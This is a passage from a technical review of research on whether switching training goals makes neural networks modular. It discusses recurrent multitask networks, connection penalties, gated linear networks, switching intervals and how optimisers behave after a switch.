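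Even without an explicit cue, the ordinary inputs can reveal the task. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 recurrent networks trained on five choice tasks at once. After training, the explicit cue was largely redundant for four of the tasks. It remained critical for the fifth, in which the options arrived one after another and the network had to remember them. In the retina task, by contrast, the same pictures occur under both goals, so the pictures don't reveal whether the goal is AND or OR.

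*Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* argues that the unambiguous context signals in earlier models leave little chance to see how a network could discover the context for itself.

### The lack of a direct recurrent test

No published experiment appears to have trained a recurrent network on uncued, switching goals with shared subgoals and then measured its modularity. Some recent experiments use switching goals but start with networks that already have modules.

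*Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) trained recurrent networks on two tasks in alternating phases, with the incoming task set to a new difficulty at each switch. Some of the networks had an added module modelled on the cerebellum. These networks accumulated about 77 per cent more learning progress over the whole experiment than the plain recurrent networks, and they adapted faster after each switch. This supports the idea that a modular design helps when tasks alternate, but it is not evidence that alternation makes a plain network modular.

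*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a single recurrent network with a pair of recurrent modules. In the pair, one module receives the stimuli for task A and the other receives those for task B. The modules have no recurrent connections between them and share only the output layer. Task identity does more here than a cue would, because it determines which units receive the input.

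The remaining evidence comes from networks that start without modules and learn several tasks together, usually with a cue that identifies the task. These experiments can test whether shared subgoals produce modules under gradient descent, but not whether switching between goals contributes to modularity.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Much of this work uses 20 tasks that neuroscientists introduced in 2019, modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. In one task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in another, in the opposite direction. In delayed versions of both, it must remember the direction before responding. In other tasks, it judges which of two stimuli is stronger or whether two stimuli match. The tasks therefore share subgoals, such as remembering a direction or reversing it.

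The original networks had 256 recurrent units and one cue input for each task, and they trained on the tasks in random order. The researchers measured how much each unit's response varied with the stimulus in each task, then grouped units with similar profiles into about a dozen clusters. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired performance on tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Another cluster was active when the network compared two stimuli, whether they appeared simultaneously or were separated by a delay.

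These clusters resemble the modules that Kashtan and Alon described, in that several goals use the same part. For example, the immediate and delayed versions of the reversal task both use a cluster that reverses directions. The network could also perform the delayed reversal task without that task's cue when the researchers instead gave it the sum of the cues for immediate reversal and delayed response, minus the cue for immediate response.

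However, the clusters depended heavily on the nonlinearity. The researchers trained 256 variants of the network. Among those that learned the tasks, more than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh or rectified tanh had only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. An L1 penalty on the weights made much less difference, unlike in the feedforward networks of Shi and colleagues. Shared subgoals were therefore not enough to produce separate groups of units.

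In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the mechanism behind such clusters in networks trained on 15 related tasks. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. When a task requires the network to remember a direction, the fixed points form a ring, and each point stores one direction. During the delay, the activity settles near the point for the remembered direction.

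A network trained on two memory tasks, one with a response in the remembered direction and one in the opposite direction, used the same ring for both but moved to a different part of it depending on the cue. Driscoll and colleagues checked this by gradually changing the cue from one task to the other and following the fixed points, which shifted smoothly without disappearing. Tasks that required the network to remember only a category shared a pair of fixed points instead of a ring. Tasks with little in common, such as an immediate response towards a stimulus and a delayed response away from one, did not share dynamics while the stimulus was present.

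Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable patterns dynamical motifs. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units carried out the motifs. Silencing the cluster that turned a memory into a delayed response disrupted the dynamics during the response but not while the stimulus was present. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but in combinations of units instead of individual units. Rotating the hidden layer hides modules from a search of single units in the same way.

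Their explanation is that motifs that might interfere with one another need separate directions in the space of activities. If units cannot be negative and training penalises their activity, the separate directions with the lowest penalty are those of individual units. Positivity alone may not be enough, since rectified tanh units are never negative either, and the original 20-task networks that used them usually formed only two clusters.

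Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large on the two memory tasks, without noise, and both tasks still used the same motifs, so the sharing did not depend on a shortage of units. By contrast, Béna and Goodman's two-module networks specialised only when resources were scarce. The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. A large network can reuse one memory mechanism for several tasks without confining it to a small group of units.

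Both sets of networks show that joint training with a cue can produce parts that match shared subgoals. Neither experiment measured Q or compared joint training with alternating blocks of tasks. An experiment that finds modules after switching between cued tasks would therefore need a joint-training control, because the clusters might have formed without switching.

### Adding connections and tasks during training

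Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, measured structural modularity in recurrent networks on the same 20 tasks. They took the absolute values of the recurrent weights and calculated a version of Q for directed connections:

$$Q=\frac1m\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_i^{\mathrm{in}}k_j^{\mathrm{out}}}{m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ in one direction, and $m$ is the total strength of all connections. The total incoming strength of unit $i$ is $k_i^{\mathrm{in}}$, and the total outgoing strength of unit $j$ is $k_j^{\mathrm{out}}$. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same module and 0 otherwise. Unlike the undirected version, this formula treats the connection from one unit to another separately from the connection back.

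In the first experiment, Wu and Gu varied the number of tasks and recurrent units, with five runs for each combination. With 64 or 32 units, Q had no apparent relation to the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, Q rose with the number of tasks, and the 16-unit networks that learned only three tasks had a clearly lower Q than the others.

The smaller networks also performed worse, because they had too little capacity for so many tasks. Wu and Gu suggest that modules help a small network reuse its few units. This is plausible, but Q rose in networks that had not fully learned their tasks, so the rise might reflect incomplete learning instead of efficient reuse. Comparing networks of different sizes at equal accuracy would help separate these explanations.

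In the second experiment, the networks had 84 hidden units and started with no recurrent connections. They gained 10 every 500 batches until they had 800, about 11 per cent of the possible number. The controls had the same number of units and all 800 connections from the start. Wu and Gu used three rules for placing connections: at random, with a preference for short distances taken from data on the human cortex, or a mixture of both. Under every rule, the growing networks reached a higher Q than the controls, over ten runs each.

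In this experiment, only the connections were added incrementally, although the paper's title refers to incremental multi-task learning. Tasks were chosen at random throughout training. The goal changed from batch to batch, but switching this fast is close to joint training.

Growth also gives older connections more time to train. The first 10 can train for about 40,000 batches and the last 10 for only about 500. If older connections end up stronger, the weights become more uneven, which could account for some of the rise in Q. Wu and Gu plot Q but don't report its numerical values, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the effects of switching or penalties. Measuring Q in shuffled copies of the trained networks would show how much of the difference comes from uneven weights.

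*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares recurrent networks that learn a single task, several tasks at once, or several tasks introduced in sequence. Multitask networks were more modular than single-task networks, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks whose tasks were introduced in sequence were the most modular, and they also performed better than the others after selective pruning of their connections.

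This is the closest recurrent result to modularly varying goals, because the demands on the network change during training. But the training adds new tasks instead of switching back and forth between goals. Under modularly varying goals, each switch makes part of the old solution wrong, and a later switch makes it right again. When tasks accumulate and a cue distinguishes them, the old solutions stay correct. The network has to learn new tasks without losing the old ones, and that could favour separate modules even if the tasks shared no subgoals.

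Learning tasks in sequence can also have the opposite effect. In the study that introduced the original 20-task networks, some networks learned several tasks one after another, with a method that protected the weights most important for earlier tasks. Two of the tasks required the network to attend to one kind of stimulus and ignore another. Most units in these networks took part about equally in both tasks, whereas mixed training had produced many units that took part in only one. Units were similarly shared between the two tasks in networks where only some of the weights could change.

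The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns the modularity of the network and the other how individual units divide their activity between tasks. But they show that knowing a network learned its tasks incrementally isn't enough to predict whether it will form modules. Protecting old weights makes a network more likely to build new solutions from existing parts, while without that protection it can reorganise as tasks are added.

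Separable parts in a task may also not be enough on their own to make a network modular. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to maintain two independent memories. The networks' units responded to mixtures of the two memories unless training also minimised the mutual information between two predefined groups of units, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other.

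### A penalty on long connections

The clusters in the 20-task networks were groups of units with similar roles. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, asked whether a connection cost could also make such groups compact in space, as they are in the brain. They placed 400 hidden units on a square grid and trained the network jointly on the 20 tasks with a cue. The training loss was

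$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}+\lambda\left(\sum|w|+A\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}|W_{ij}|\right)$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the error on the tasks. The first sum is an ordinary L1 penalty on all weights and biases. The second covers only the recurrent connections and multiplies each by the distance $d_{ij}$ between its two units. With $\lambda=0$, there is no penalty, and with $A=0$, the penalty is plain L1. The training program also swapped the positions of units when this shortened the strong connections.

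With the distance-based penalty, about 100 units remained important, and those with similar roles lay close together. To test whether this was chance, Liu and colleagues shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. They counted the units that had no neighbour from their own cluster and measured the area each cluster covered. Both values were far below the shuffled ones with the distance-based penalty, but within the range of chance with plain L1 or no penalty. The main findings also held in a version with 84 more complex tasks.

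L1 may still have produced modules. Without a distance term, two units can swap places on the grid without changing the error or the penalty, so nothing in training made the clusters compact. Q ignores position, so it could be high in an L1 network whose modules are scattered over the grid. Liu and colleagues compared spatial arrangement, so their result doesn't rank the three conditions by Q.

The experiments did show that compact modules need not reduce performance. With units on a square grid, the distance-based penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than plain L1. With units on a line, the two penalties gave about the same trade-off. Every network trained on all the tasks together, so any increase in modularity came from the penalty and not from changing goals.

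### Context-dependent tasks and the form of the input

A task cue can itself produce modules if the network needs to combine it with other inputs. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studied this in feedforward networks with a single hidden layer. It gives the example of a shopper judging the ripeness of fruit. The fruit's features are the same whether it is for today or for later in the week, but the right choice differs.

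Their networks typically received three features relevant to the decision, four irrelevant ones, and a signal showing which of two contexts applied. Each task was a yes-or-no classification, with a randomly chosen rule for each context. The experimenters varied the number of tasks the network had to solve at once and the form of the input. In the low-dimensional form, each feature had its own direction, so shape and colour varied independently. In the high-dimensional form, each direction represented a specific combination of all the features, such as a green square or a red circle. Intermediate inputs blended the two forms.

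Johnston and Fusi distinguish explicit modularity, in which some units are active in only one context, from implicit modularity, in which the activity for each context occupies its own directions but all units may take part. They found three outcomes:

| Form of the input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Explicit modules | Explicit modules |
| High-dimensional | No modules | Implicit modules |

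The retina features can show why low-dimensional inputs favour explicit modules. Suppose the network must output $L$ when $c=0$ and $R$ when $c=1$. No single threshold on a weighted sum of $L$, $R$ and $c$ can do this. The inputs $(L,R,c)=(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ require "true", while $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ require "false". Each pair adds up to $(1,1,1)$, so any weighted sum has the same average over both pairs, and a threshold cannot separate them.

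Two ReLU units solve the problem:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,L-c),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,R+c-1)$$

When $c=0$, the first unit outputs $L$ and the second outputs 0. When $c=1$, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs $R$. Their sum is correct in both contexts, and each unit is active in only one.

Switching between AND and OR does not create this need, because a weighted sum of $L$, $R$ and the cue can solve both goals, as in the example with a threshold of 1.5. Even with a cue, training on the original pair of retina goals should therefore encourage little specialisation by goal, and less than training on goals that depend on different halves of the retina.

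Dividing the examples by context is often only one of several solutions. With a single task, the network might instead divide them by one of the decision features and still classify them correctly. Each additional task rules out some of these alternatives but never the division by context. Johnston and Fusi calculated that the alternatives disappear quickly as tasks are added, and their networks trained on more tasks developed more specialised subspaces.

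A network with high-dimensional inputs does not need modules, because a linear output can already separate the combinations of features and context. For inputs of intermediate dimensionality, Johnston and Fusi propose that explicit modules form when the network learns faster from the part of the input that keeps features separate than from the part that mixes them.

These modules differ from those in the 2005 experiments because the network divides its units by context, not by feature, even though both contexts use the same three features. A unit active in only one context cannot be a part that both goals share. Researchers who only count units with a preferred goal could therefore mistake separate solutions for shared parts. The 20-task networks are closer to having shared subgoals, because their clusters served several tasks.

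The measure of explicit modularity is also lenient in places. When Johnston and Fusi mapped the boundary between the three outcomes, they counted a network as explicitly modular if at least 5 per cent of its hidden units were active in only one context. This threshold identifies where specialisation begins, but most of the network could still be mixed.

Networks with modular activity learned new contexts faster when these were related to the old ones, but networks with unstructured activity did better on unrelated contexts. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, draw the same contrast for related and unrelated tasks. A switching experiment that tests adaptation only on related goals would miss this possible disadvantage of modularity.

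Initial weights can matter as much as inputs. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* compares rich learning, in which training reorganises the hidden layers, with lazy learning, in which they stay close to their random starting point. In convolutional networks trained on a context-dependent task with pictures of trees, rich learning gave the two contexts separate directions in the intermediate layers, while lazy learning left no trace of the tasks in the hidden layers. A null result from a lazily trained network would be little evidence about the effect of the goals, because its hidden units barely learn.

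### Reinforcement learning

Chen, who ran the image experiments with Murata, also applied varying goals to agents that learn from rewards. *Designing Neural Network for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting Inspired by Brain Modularity* (Chen, 2022) compared agents trained only on their immediate environment with agents that alternated between it and environments that differed in time or space. When both groups were then placed in an environment they had not trained on, the accuracy of the alternating agents fell less.

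This is a positive result for adaptation, but Chen reports accuracy, not modularity. As with the image classes, the benefit could come from more varied training rather than from alternation. An agent may also recognise its environment from its observations, which would then act as a task cue.

In the project's final year, Chen extended the method to several agents learning together. In some representative examples, each agent learned several environments without catastrophic forgetting. Again, this doesn't show how the agents' networks were organised.

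The clearest modules in reinforcement learning are still the movement modules that Soligo and colleagues obtained with a connection cost and fixed goals. These modules had similar structure across random starts. In the two-key task, some networks had no connections to one of the actions, but the agent could still select it when the other actions' scores were low enough. When Soligo and colleagues kept raising the connection cost after the modules had fully separated, the agents relied more and more on information about the goal until they used nothing else. Beyond a certain point, their rewards collapsed.

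## How the switching schedule changes the result

Chen and Murata switched goals every epoch, the reader who ran the digit test switched every ten epochs, and Kashtan and Alon switched every 20 generations. Whether an interval is short or long depends on how far the weights move, or how far a population evolves, before the goal changes again. If the weights barely move, they follow the average of the goals, and switching amounts to joint training. Switching becomes a series of fixed goals if the weights settle completely and lose the previous solution. An effect that depends on switching itself has to appear between these extremes.

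### Very short intervals

The difference between fast switching and joint training can be calculated. Suppose that training spends a short time $\tau$ on goal 1 and then the same time on goal 2. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two errors, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their matrices of second derivatives. Compared with joint training for the same total time, the weights end up displaced by approximately

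$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\left(H_2g_1-H_1g_2\right)$$

The displacement arises because learning goal 1 moves the weights to a place where the error on goal 2 has a slightly different slope. If goal 2 comes first, the displacement has the opposite sign.

When two goals alternate strictly, this displacement does not build up, because the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2 can also be read as 2-then-1 pairs. It only leaves the weights slightly to one side after each block of goal 1 and slightly to the other after each block of goal 2. For a given amount of training, the lasting difference from joint training is proportional to $\tau^2$. Halving a short interval therefore cuts that difference to about a quarter, so a null result at very short intervals would be weak evidence about switching in general.

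### Switching frequency in evolution

Ellefsen and colleagues cite Clune and colleagues for the claim that modularly varying goals work only at certain frequencies of change. Clune and colleagues' experiments support this for slow switching. At the best switching rate, varying goals produced the same modularity (Q) as a connection cost did, but Q was significantly lower when the goal changed too slowly. Clune and colleagues do not discuss switching that is too fast.

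Parter and colleagues explain that if goals switch very rarely, the population evolves toward one fixed goal after another, and if they switch too fast, it has no time to absorb information about each one. In their simulations, the workable range of switching rates covered several orders of magnitude. However, they were discussing how readily the evolved circuits and molecules adapt to new goals, not the modularity score Q.

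*How evolution learns to generalise* shows what happens outside the workable range. Its simulations evolved a network of interacting genes that produced a pattern with four parts, each with two valid states. Eight combinations of these states counted as valid patterns, and three of those patterns took turns as the goal. Every run lasted 24 million generations.

| Generations per goal | Patterns that the evolved network tended to produce |
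|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise, with the most common features of the three goals |
| 40,000 | All three goals and three new combinations of their parts |
| 2,000,000 | The first two goals |
| 4,000,000 | The first goal only |

Joint training would also produce the compromise seen at two generations if one network had to satisfy conflicting goals without a cue. The mutations here changed all the connections slightly, so this search was more like gradient descent than Kashtan and Alon's was. But after a very long interval, a network trained by gradient descent would normally keep its solution to the last goal, whereas these networks kept their solution to the first because evolution had fixed it too firmly to change.

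No switching interval alone led to all eight valid patterns. Combining the best schedule, 20,000 generations per goal, with an L1 penalty on connections produced all eight, while an L2 penalty helped only slightly. The study measured the patterns the networks produced, not the modularity of their connections.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports another evolutionary model with alternating targets. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or when only half of the target changed. An earlier model by other researchers produced modules by presenting two partly overlapping targets simultaneously. Alternating targets might therefore be less effective at producing modules than presenting them together, but the two models also differed in how they represented genes and in the kind of disturbance they applied.

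### Intervals from 1 to 100 epochs

The main gradient-descent experiment on switching intervals comes from Chen and Murata's 2020 conference paper, *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*. It uses yes-or-no tasks on CIFAR-10, as the Q measurements described earlier did, but with airplanes and ships as the first two goals. Further goals came from a fixed list of automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses and trucks. Chen and Murata trained networks on 2 to 10 of these goals for at least 600 epochs, switching goals at intervals of 1 to 100 epochs. They then trained each network on airplanes again and recorded how quickly its accuracy rose.

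With two goals, the networks reached 96.5 per cent training accuracy on airplanes within a few epochs, compared with 90 per cent for always answering "no". When the goal switched every epoch, networks with any number of goals learned airplanes faster than a network trained only on ships, although more goals meant slower relearning. Longer intervals between switches reduced this advantage, and at 100 epochs, networks with more than six goals had lost it.

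Chen and Murata conclude that the interval between switches must be short when there are many goals but can be longer when there are few. Longer intervals also improved accuracy during training, for example with three goals. With few goals, a fairly long interval may therefore improve accuracy without slowing relearning much.

The number of goals and the interval together determine how long a network has gone without training on airplanes. Since airplanes came first in every cycle and each run ended with a complete cycle, the gap is the interval multiplied by one less than the number of goals:

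| Number of goals | Gap at interval 1 | Gap at interval 10 | Gap at interval 20 | Gap at interval 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
| 5 | 4 epochs | 40 epochs | 80 epochs | 400 epochs |
| 10 | 9 epochs | 90 epochs | 180 epochs | 900 epochs |

Ordinary forgetting over these gaps could explain why many goals need short intervals. At an interval of 100 epochs, a run with more than six goals went through the list only once. The network trained on airplanes for the first 100 epochs and never returned to them, so the run was a series of fixed goals.

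The list also confounds the number of goals with their type, because the first three are vehicles and the next six are animals. Chen and Murata found that birds, cats and dogs were harder to learn. Drawing the goals at random for each run would separate the two effects.

The comparison with the ship network has another weakness. The ship network had never trained on airplanes, so it was learning that goal for the first time, while the switching networks had spent up to half their training on airplanes and were relearning it. The ship network also trained at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, though Chen and Murata judge the difference in results too large for the learning rate alone to explain. A better control would train on airplanes, then on ships for as long as the gap in the table, and then on airplanes again.

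In the conference paper, Chen and Murata counted small connection patterns, called motifs, among the channels of the convolutional layers. In a bifan, two units connect to the same two units in a later layer. In a diamond, one unit connects to two others, which both connect to a fourth. After removing the weakest connections, they found more bifans and diamonds in trained networks than in networks with random weights, and the difference was larger after switching than under a fixed goal. They take this as a sign of modularity, but they don't report Q, so the paper doesn't show how modularity depends on the switching interval.

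A network can have more bifans without being more modular. Suppose eight connections link two layers of four units each. If the connections form two separate groups, each with two units connected to the same two units in the next layer, there are two bifans and Q is 0.5. If two units in the first layer instead each connect to all four in the next, there are six bifans, but the highest possible Q is 0. The motif counts may show that strong connections share the same units, but not that the network has separate parts.

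### Gates that learn faster than weights

*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, by Sandbrink, Bauer, Proca and colleagues, gives a more detailed account of how the interval affects specialisation. Their main network contains several weight matrices, each multiplied by a single number called a gate:

$$y=\sum_p c^pW^px$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $W^p$ is one of the matrices and $c^p$ is its gate. Each task is to match the outputs of a different fixed matrix, called the teacher. Tasks alternate in blocks, and the network isn't told which task it is on. Gradient descent trains the weights and the gates, so the network can respond to a switch by changing either.

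With two tasks and two matrices, a pair of numbers $w^p$ can describe how much of each teacher a matrix contains. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the correct output and the actual one, the learning rules become

$$\tau_w\frac{dw^p}{dt}=c^p\varepsilon,\qquad \tau_c\frac{dc^p}{dt}=w^p\cdot\varepsilon-\text{slope of the penalties}$$

The constants $\tau_w$ and $\tau_c$ set how slowly the weights and gates change. In the main simulation they are 1.3 and 0.03, so the gates change about 43 times as fast as the weights.

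Suppose the first matrix is 0.6 of teacher 1 plus 0.4 of teacher 2, the second is 0.4 of teacher 1 plus 0.6 of teacher 2, and both gates are 0.5. The output is then half of each teacher, or (0.5, 0.5). If teacher 1 is active, the correct output is (1, 0), so the error is (0.5, −0.5). Ignoring the penalties, the slope is 0.1 for the first gate and −0.1 for the second, so the first gate opens and the second closes. Each matrix's weight changes are proportional to its gate, so the first matrix now learns more from teacher 1 than the second does.

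After the switch to teacher 2, the error reverses. The second gate opens, and the second matrix does most of the learning. As the matrices specialise, the gates change faster. If the first matrix contains 0.9 of teacher 1 and 0.1 of teacher 2, and the second contains the reverse, the same error gives gate slopes of 0.4 and −0.4, four times as steep as before. The network then adapts to each switch more by changing its gates and less by changing its weights.

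Fast gates also protect what the matrices have learned. Let $\bar c$ be the difference between the two gates, and let $\bar w$ be 1 when each matrix matches its own teacher and 0 when the matrices do not differ. For specialised matrices that are symmetric with respect to the two tasks, Sandbrink and colleagues derive

$$\bar w=\sqrt{1-\frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\left(1-\bar c^{\,2}\right)}$$

Midway through a switch, the two gates are equal and $\bar c$ is 0. If gates and weights have the same time constant, specialisation has fallen to 0.71 by then. With the constants from the main simulation, it falls only to 0.994. A large matrix can slow the weights down by itself, so in high-dimensional tasks the gates do not need a shorter time constant.

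### What the constraints on the gates do

One penalty discourages negative gate values, and another keeps the sum of the gates' absolute values near 1. Without a limit on the gates, the network could make a gate larger and its matrix smaller without changing the output.

The penalty on negative gate values removes many mixed solutions. Suppose one matrix is the sum of the two teachers and the other is teacher 1 minus teacher 2. Gates of ½ and ½ reproduce teacher 1, and gates of ½ and −½ reproduce teacher 2. The same mixture of sums and differences worked well in the retina and digit examples. If the gates cannot be negative, these matrices cannot reproduce teacher 2.

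Both penalties still allow some mixed solutions. If the matrices contain (2, −1) and (−1, 2), gates of ⅔ and ⅓ reproduce teacher 1, and swapping the gates reproduces teacher 2. The penalties therefore allow specialisation without forcing it, as Sandbrink and colleagues also say, and whether the network specialises depends on how it learns.

In the control for the main simulation, Sandbrink and colleagues removed both penalties and made the gates change as slowly as the weights. This network also reached a low error in the early blocks, but its adaptation never sped up. Both matrices followed whichever teacher was active, the gates did not close, and the network overwrote its previous solution at every switch. In a longer comparison, adaptation slowed with practice.

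That control changes two things at once. Another experiment trained networks on three tasks and then on sums of those tasks. Its control network had fast gates but no penalties, and it adapted to the sums much more slowly than the network with penalties, so fast gates alone were not enough for fast adaptation.

### Block length

Sandbrink and colleagues varied block length while keeping the total training time constant, so longer blocks meant fewer switches. Specialisation, measured by the cosine similarity between the learned matrices and the teachers, increased with block length. This is surprising, because a block on one task might be expected to undo what an equally long block on the other task had done. Specialisation also depended on the speed of the gates and the strength of the penalties.

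Their explanation begins with early training, when the matrices are nearly identical. They estimate that the gain in specialisation from a pair of blocks is proportional to the square of the block length. Doubling the length then quadruples the gain from each pair but halves the number of pairs, so the total gain doubles.

This estimate assumes that the gates are equal at the start of every block, whereas in practice they still carry the setting from the last one. In the symmetric case without penalties, the learning rules keep this quantity constant:

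$$2\tau_w\bar w^2-\tau_c\bar c^{\,2}$$

Whenever the gates return to an earlier setting, specialisation returns to its earlier value, whatever the block length. The limits on the gates can break this cycle, because the difference between the gates stops growing when one is near 1 and the other near 0, but the active matrix keeps learning as long as some error remains.

For example, with the time constants of the main simulation, if specialisation is 0.1 when the gates are equal, it rises to 0.15 by the time they differ by 1. If the gates had no limits, specialisation would return to 0.1 by the time they were next equal. But if the gates stop at a difference of 1 and the remaining error raises specialisation to 0.3, it falls only to 0.28 by the time they are next equal. A short block may end before the gates reach their limits, in which case specialisation gains nothing in this way. Real matrices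 are not perfectly symmetric early in training, so this may be only part of the reason longer blocks help.

### Networks without built-in gates

Sandbrink and colleagues found the same behaviour in an ordinary two-layer linear network with 20 hidden units when they put penalties on the second layer and trained it six times as fast as the first. The second layer played the role of the gates. Each output used different hidden units for the two tasks, and most of the change after later switches happened in that layer. Specialisation again depended on block length.

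The control had the same difference in speed but no penalties. Each of its outputs relied on several hidden units, and this pattern did not change with the task. Chen and Murata's image experiment did not compare switching with and without penalties in a network with a hidden layer, as this one does. In this linear network, switching alone did not produce specialised units. But the penalties were not ordinary weight decay, and no fixed-goal control tested whether they needed switching to have their effect.

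These two tasks had unrelated teachers, so each specialised unit was used for only one task. A further experiment comes closer to modularly varying goals. It used three teachers, A, B and C, but trained the network only on the sums A + B, A + C and B + C, so each teacher was a subgoal shared by two tasks. After 50 blocks, the three matrices in the gated network had specialised in the individual teachers, and the gates combined the matrices as each task required.

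This is one of the clearest positive results for gradient descent on goals with shared subgoals. The network was not forced to find the shared parts, because a separate matrix for each sum would have solved the tasks equally well and satisfied both penalties. However, Sandbrink and colleagues report no joint-training control for these tasks. The architecture also already contained three separate matrices, so the experiment shows that training can assign subgoals to existing modules, which is easier than forming the modules.

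The evidence from nonlinear networks is more limited. Sandbrink and colleagues added gated matrices to the end of a convolutional network already trained to recognise handwritten digits. They then alternated between two tasks, one with the usual labels and one with the labels rearranged. The network with fast, penalised gates soon recovered its accuracy after each switch, while the control had to relearn the task every time. Because the earlier layers were trained before the switching began, the experiment does not show whether switching can make them modular.

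### Blocked and interleaved training

Blocked training presents one task at a time in long stretches, while interleaved training mixes the tasks from one example or batch to the next. Interleaving is the usual practice for neural networks because it prevents forgetting. Sandbrink and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled with randomly interleaved tasks, and say their model is, to their knowledge, the first simple neural network that benefits from longer blocks.

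Part of the benefit of long blocks comes from the lack of a task cue. In the two-task model, the two teachers require different outputs for the same input. If the tasks are thoroughly mixed, the network has no information about which teacher is active, and its best output is the average, (0.5, 0.5). This gives a squared error of 0.5 on either task, compared with 1 for a network that outputs zero. In a long block, recent errors reveal the current task, so the gates can adjust to it and serve as an inferred task cue.

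Interleaving has no such disadvantage if the network receives a cue. The cued 20-task recurrent networks even separated two of their tasks more clearly under mixed training than when they learned tasks one after another. Long blocks have the clearest advantage over interleaving in producing specialisation when the goals conflict, the network has no cue, and some part of it can change quickly enough to track the current goal.

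### Fixed or random order

With two goals, a fixed order means alternating between them. If each goal is drawn at random, half of the draws repeat the current goal, so a goal lasts two intervals on average. A random schedule therefore needs intervals half as long as a fixed schedule's to keep each goal for the same average time.

With more goals, random order makes the gaps between visits uneven. In a fixed cycle of ten goals, nine blocks separate two visits to the same goal. In a random sequence, the chance that a given goal has not appeared in the last 20 blocks is about 12 per cent. So some goals may be nearly forgotten when training ends, even though the average gap is the same.

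At very short intervals, both fixed and random orders approach joint training, but a fixed order can do so more slowly. With three or more goals in a fixed cycle, the small displacements from switching can build up, and reversing the cycle reverses their direction. In random order, they cancel on average. At very long intervals, the order mainly determines which solution the network still has at the end.

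Presenting a fixed set of goals in random order also differs from sampling goals at random, because sampled goals rarely repeat. An experiment that replaces two alternating goals with hundreds of random ones changes both the order and the number of goals, so it needs intermediate conditions to separate their effects.

### What the optimiser remembers

Chen and Murata adapted a standard image network that came with the optimiser RMSprop. They replaced it with plain stochastic gradient descent, without momentum or a decaying learning rate, because RMSprop decreases the learning rate and they considered it incompatible with varying goals. A learning rate that falls throughout training would indeed give later goals less influence. But RMSprop itself works differently, by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient:

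$$v\leftarrow\rho v+(1-\rho)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\frac{g}{\sqrt v}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for one weight $w$, $v$ is the stored average and $\eta$ is the learning rate. By the end of a block the network may have learned that block's goal, so gradients and $v$ are small. When the goal switches, the gradient jumps while $v$ still reflects the old, small values, so RMSprop tends to make steps too large. With the common setting $\rho=0.9$, the first step is about 3.2 times its usual size, and the excess mostly disappears within ten steps.

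Adam, the optimiser proposed for the digit task, has a longer memory. With its usual settings, it averages the gradient over about 10 steps and the squared gradient over about 1,000. If the gradient jumps from nearly zero to a new constant value, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their usual size after a dozen steps and are still about three times that size after 100. If the goal switches while the network is still learning, momentum (the averaged gradient) also keeps pushing the weights towards the old goal.

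How much this matters depends on the interval between switches. If the goal changes every few steps, the averages cover all the goals, much as they would in joint training. At intervals of tens or hundreds of steps, averages from the old goal can affect most of the training. If each goal lasts for many thousands of steps, they affect only the beginning of each block.

Large steps after every switch could damage parts that the new goal still needs. Adam adds to this risk because it scales the step for each weight separately. A left-object detector may need almost no change when the goal switches from AND to OR, but if its weights have small, consistent gradients, Adam moves them nearly as fast as the output threshold. An experiment with Adam should therefore include runs that clear its stored gradient averages at every switch, runs that keep them, and runs with plain gradient descent, which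 has no averages to carry over.

### The goal in force during measurement

When the goal switches very often, the weights are almost the same whichever goal came last, so it hardly matters when Q is measured. When the intervals between switches are very long, the network ends up close to one trained on the last goal alone. If a switching network ends on OR and is compared with a fixed-goal network trained on AND, a difference in Q could then come from the goals rather than from switching.

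Parter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing populations under the same goal. They compared switching populations at the end of their last period with goal 1 to populations that had evolved towards goal 1 throughout. Gradient-descent experiments can do the same for every goal in the cycle and report the scores separately. Averaging the scores could hide the fact that a network is modular under one goal and mixed under another.

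It also matters when in a block modularity is measured. Just after a switch, the network may still be reorganizing, and late in a long block its modularity may already be decaying. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, this decay becomes important when the switching interval approaches $1/\varepsilon$. Measurements at the beginning, middle and end of a block would show whether a low score means that modules never formed or that they had started to disappear.

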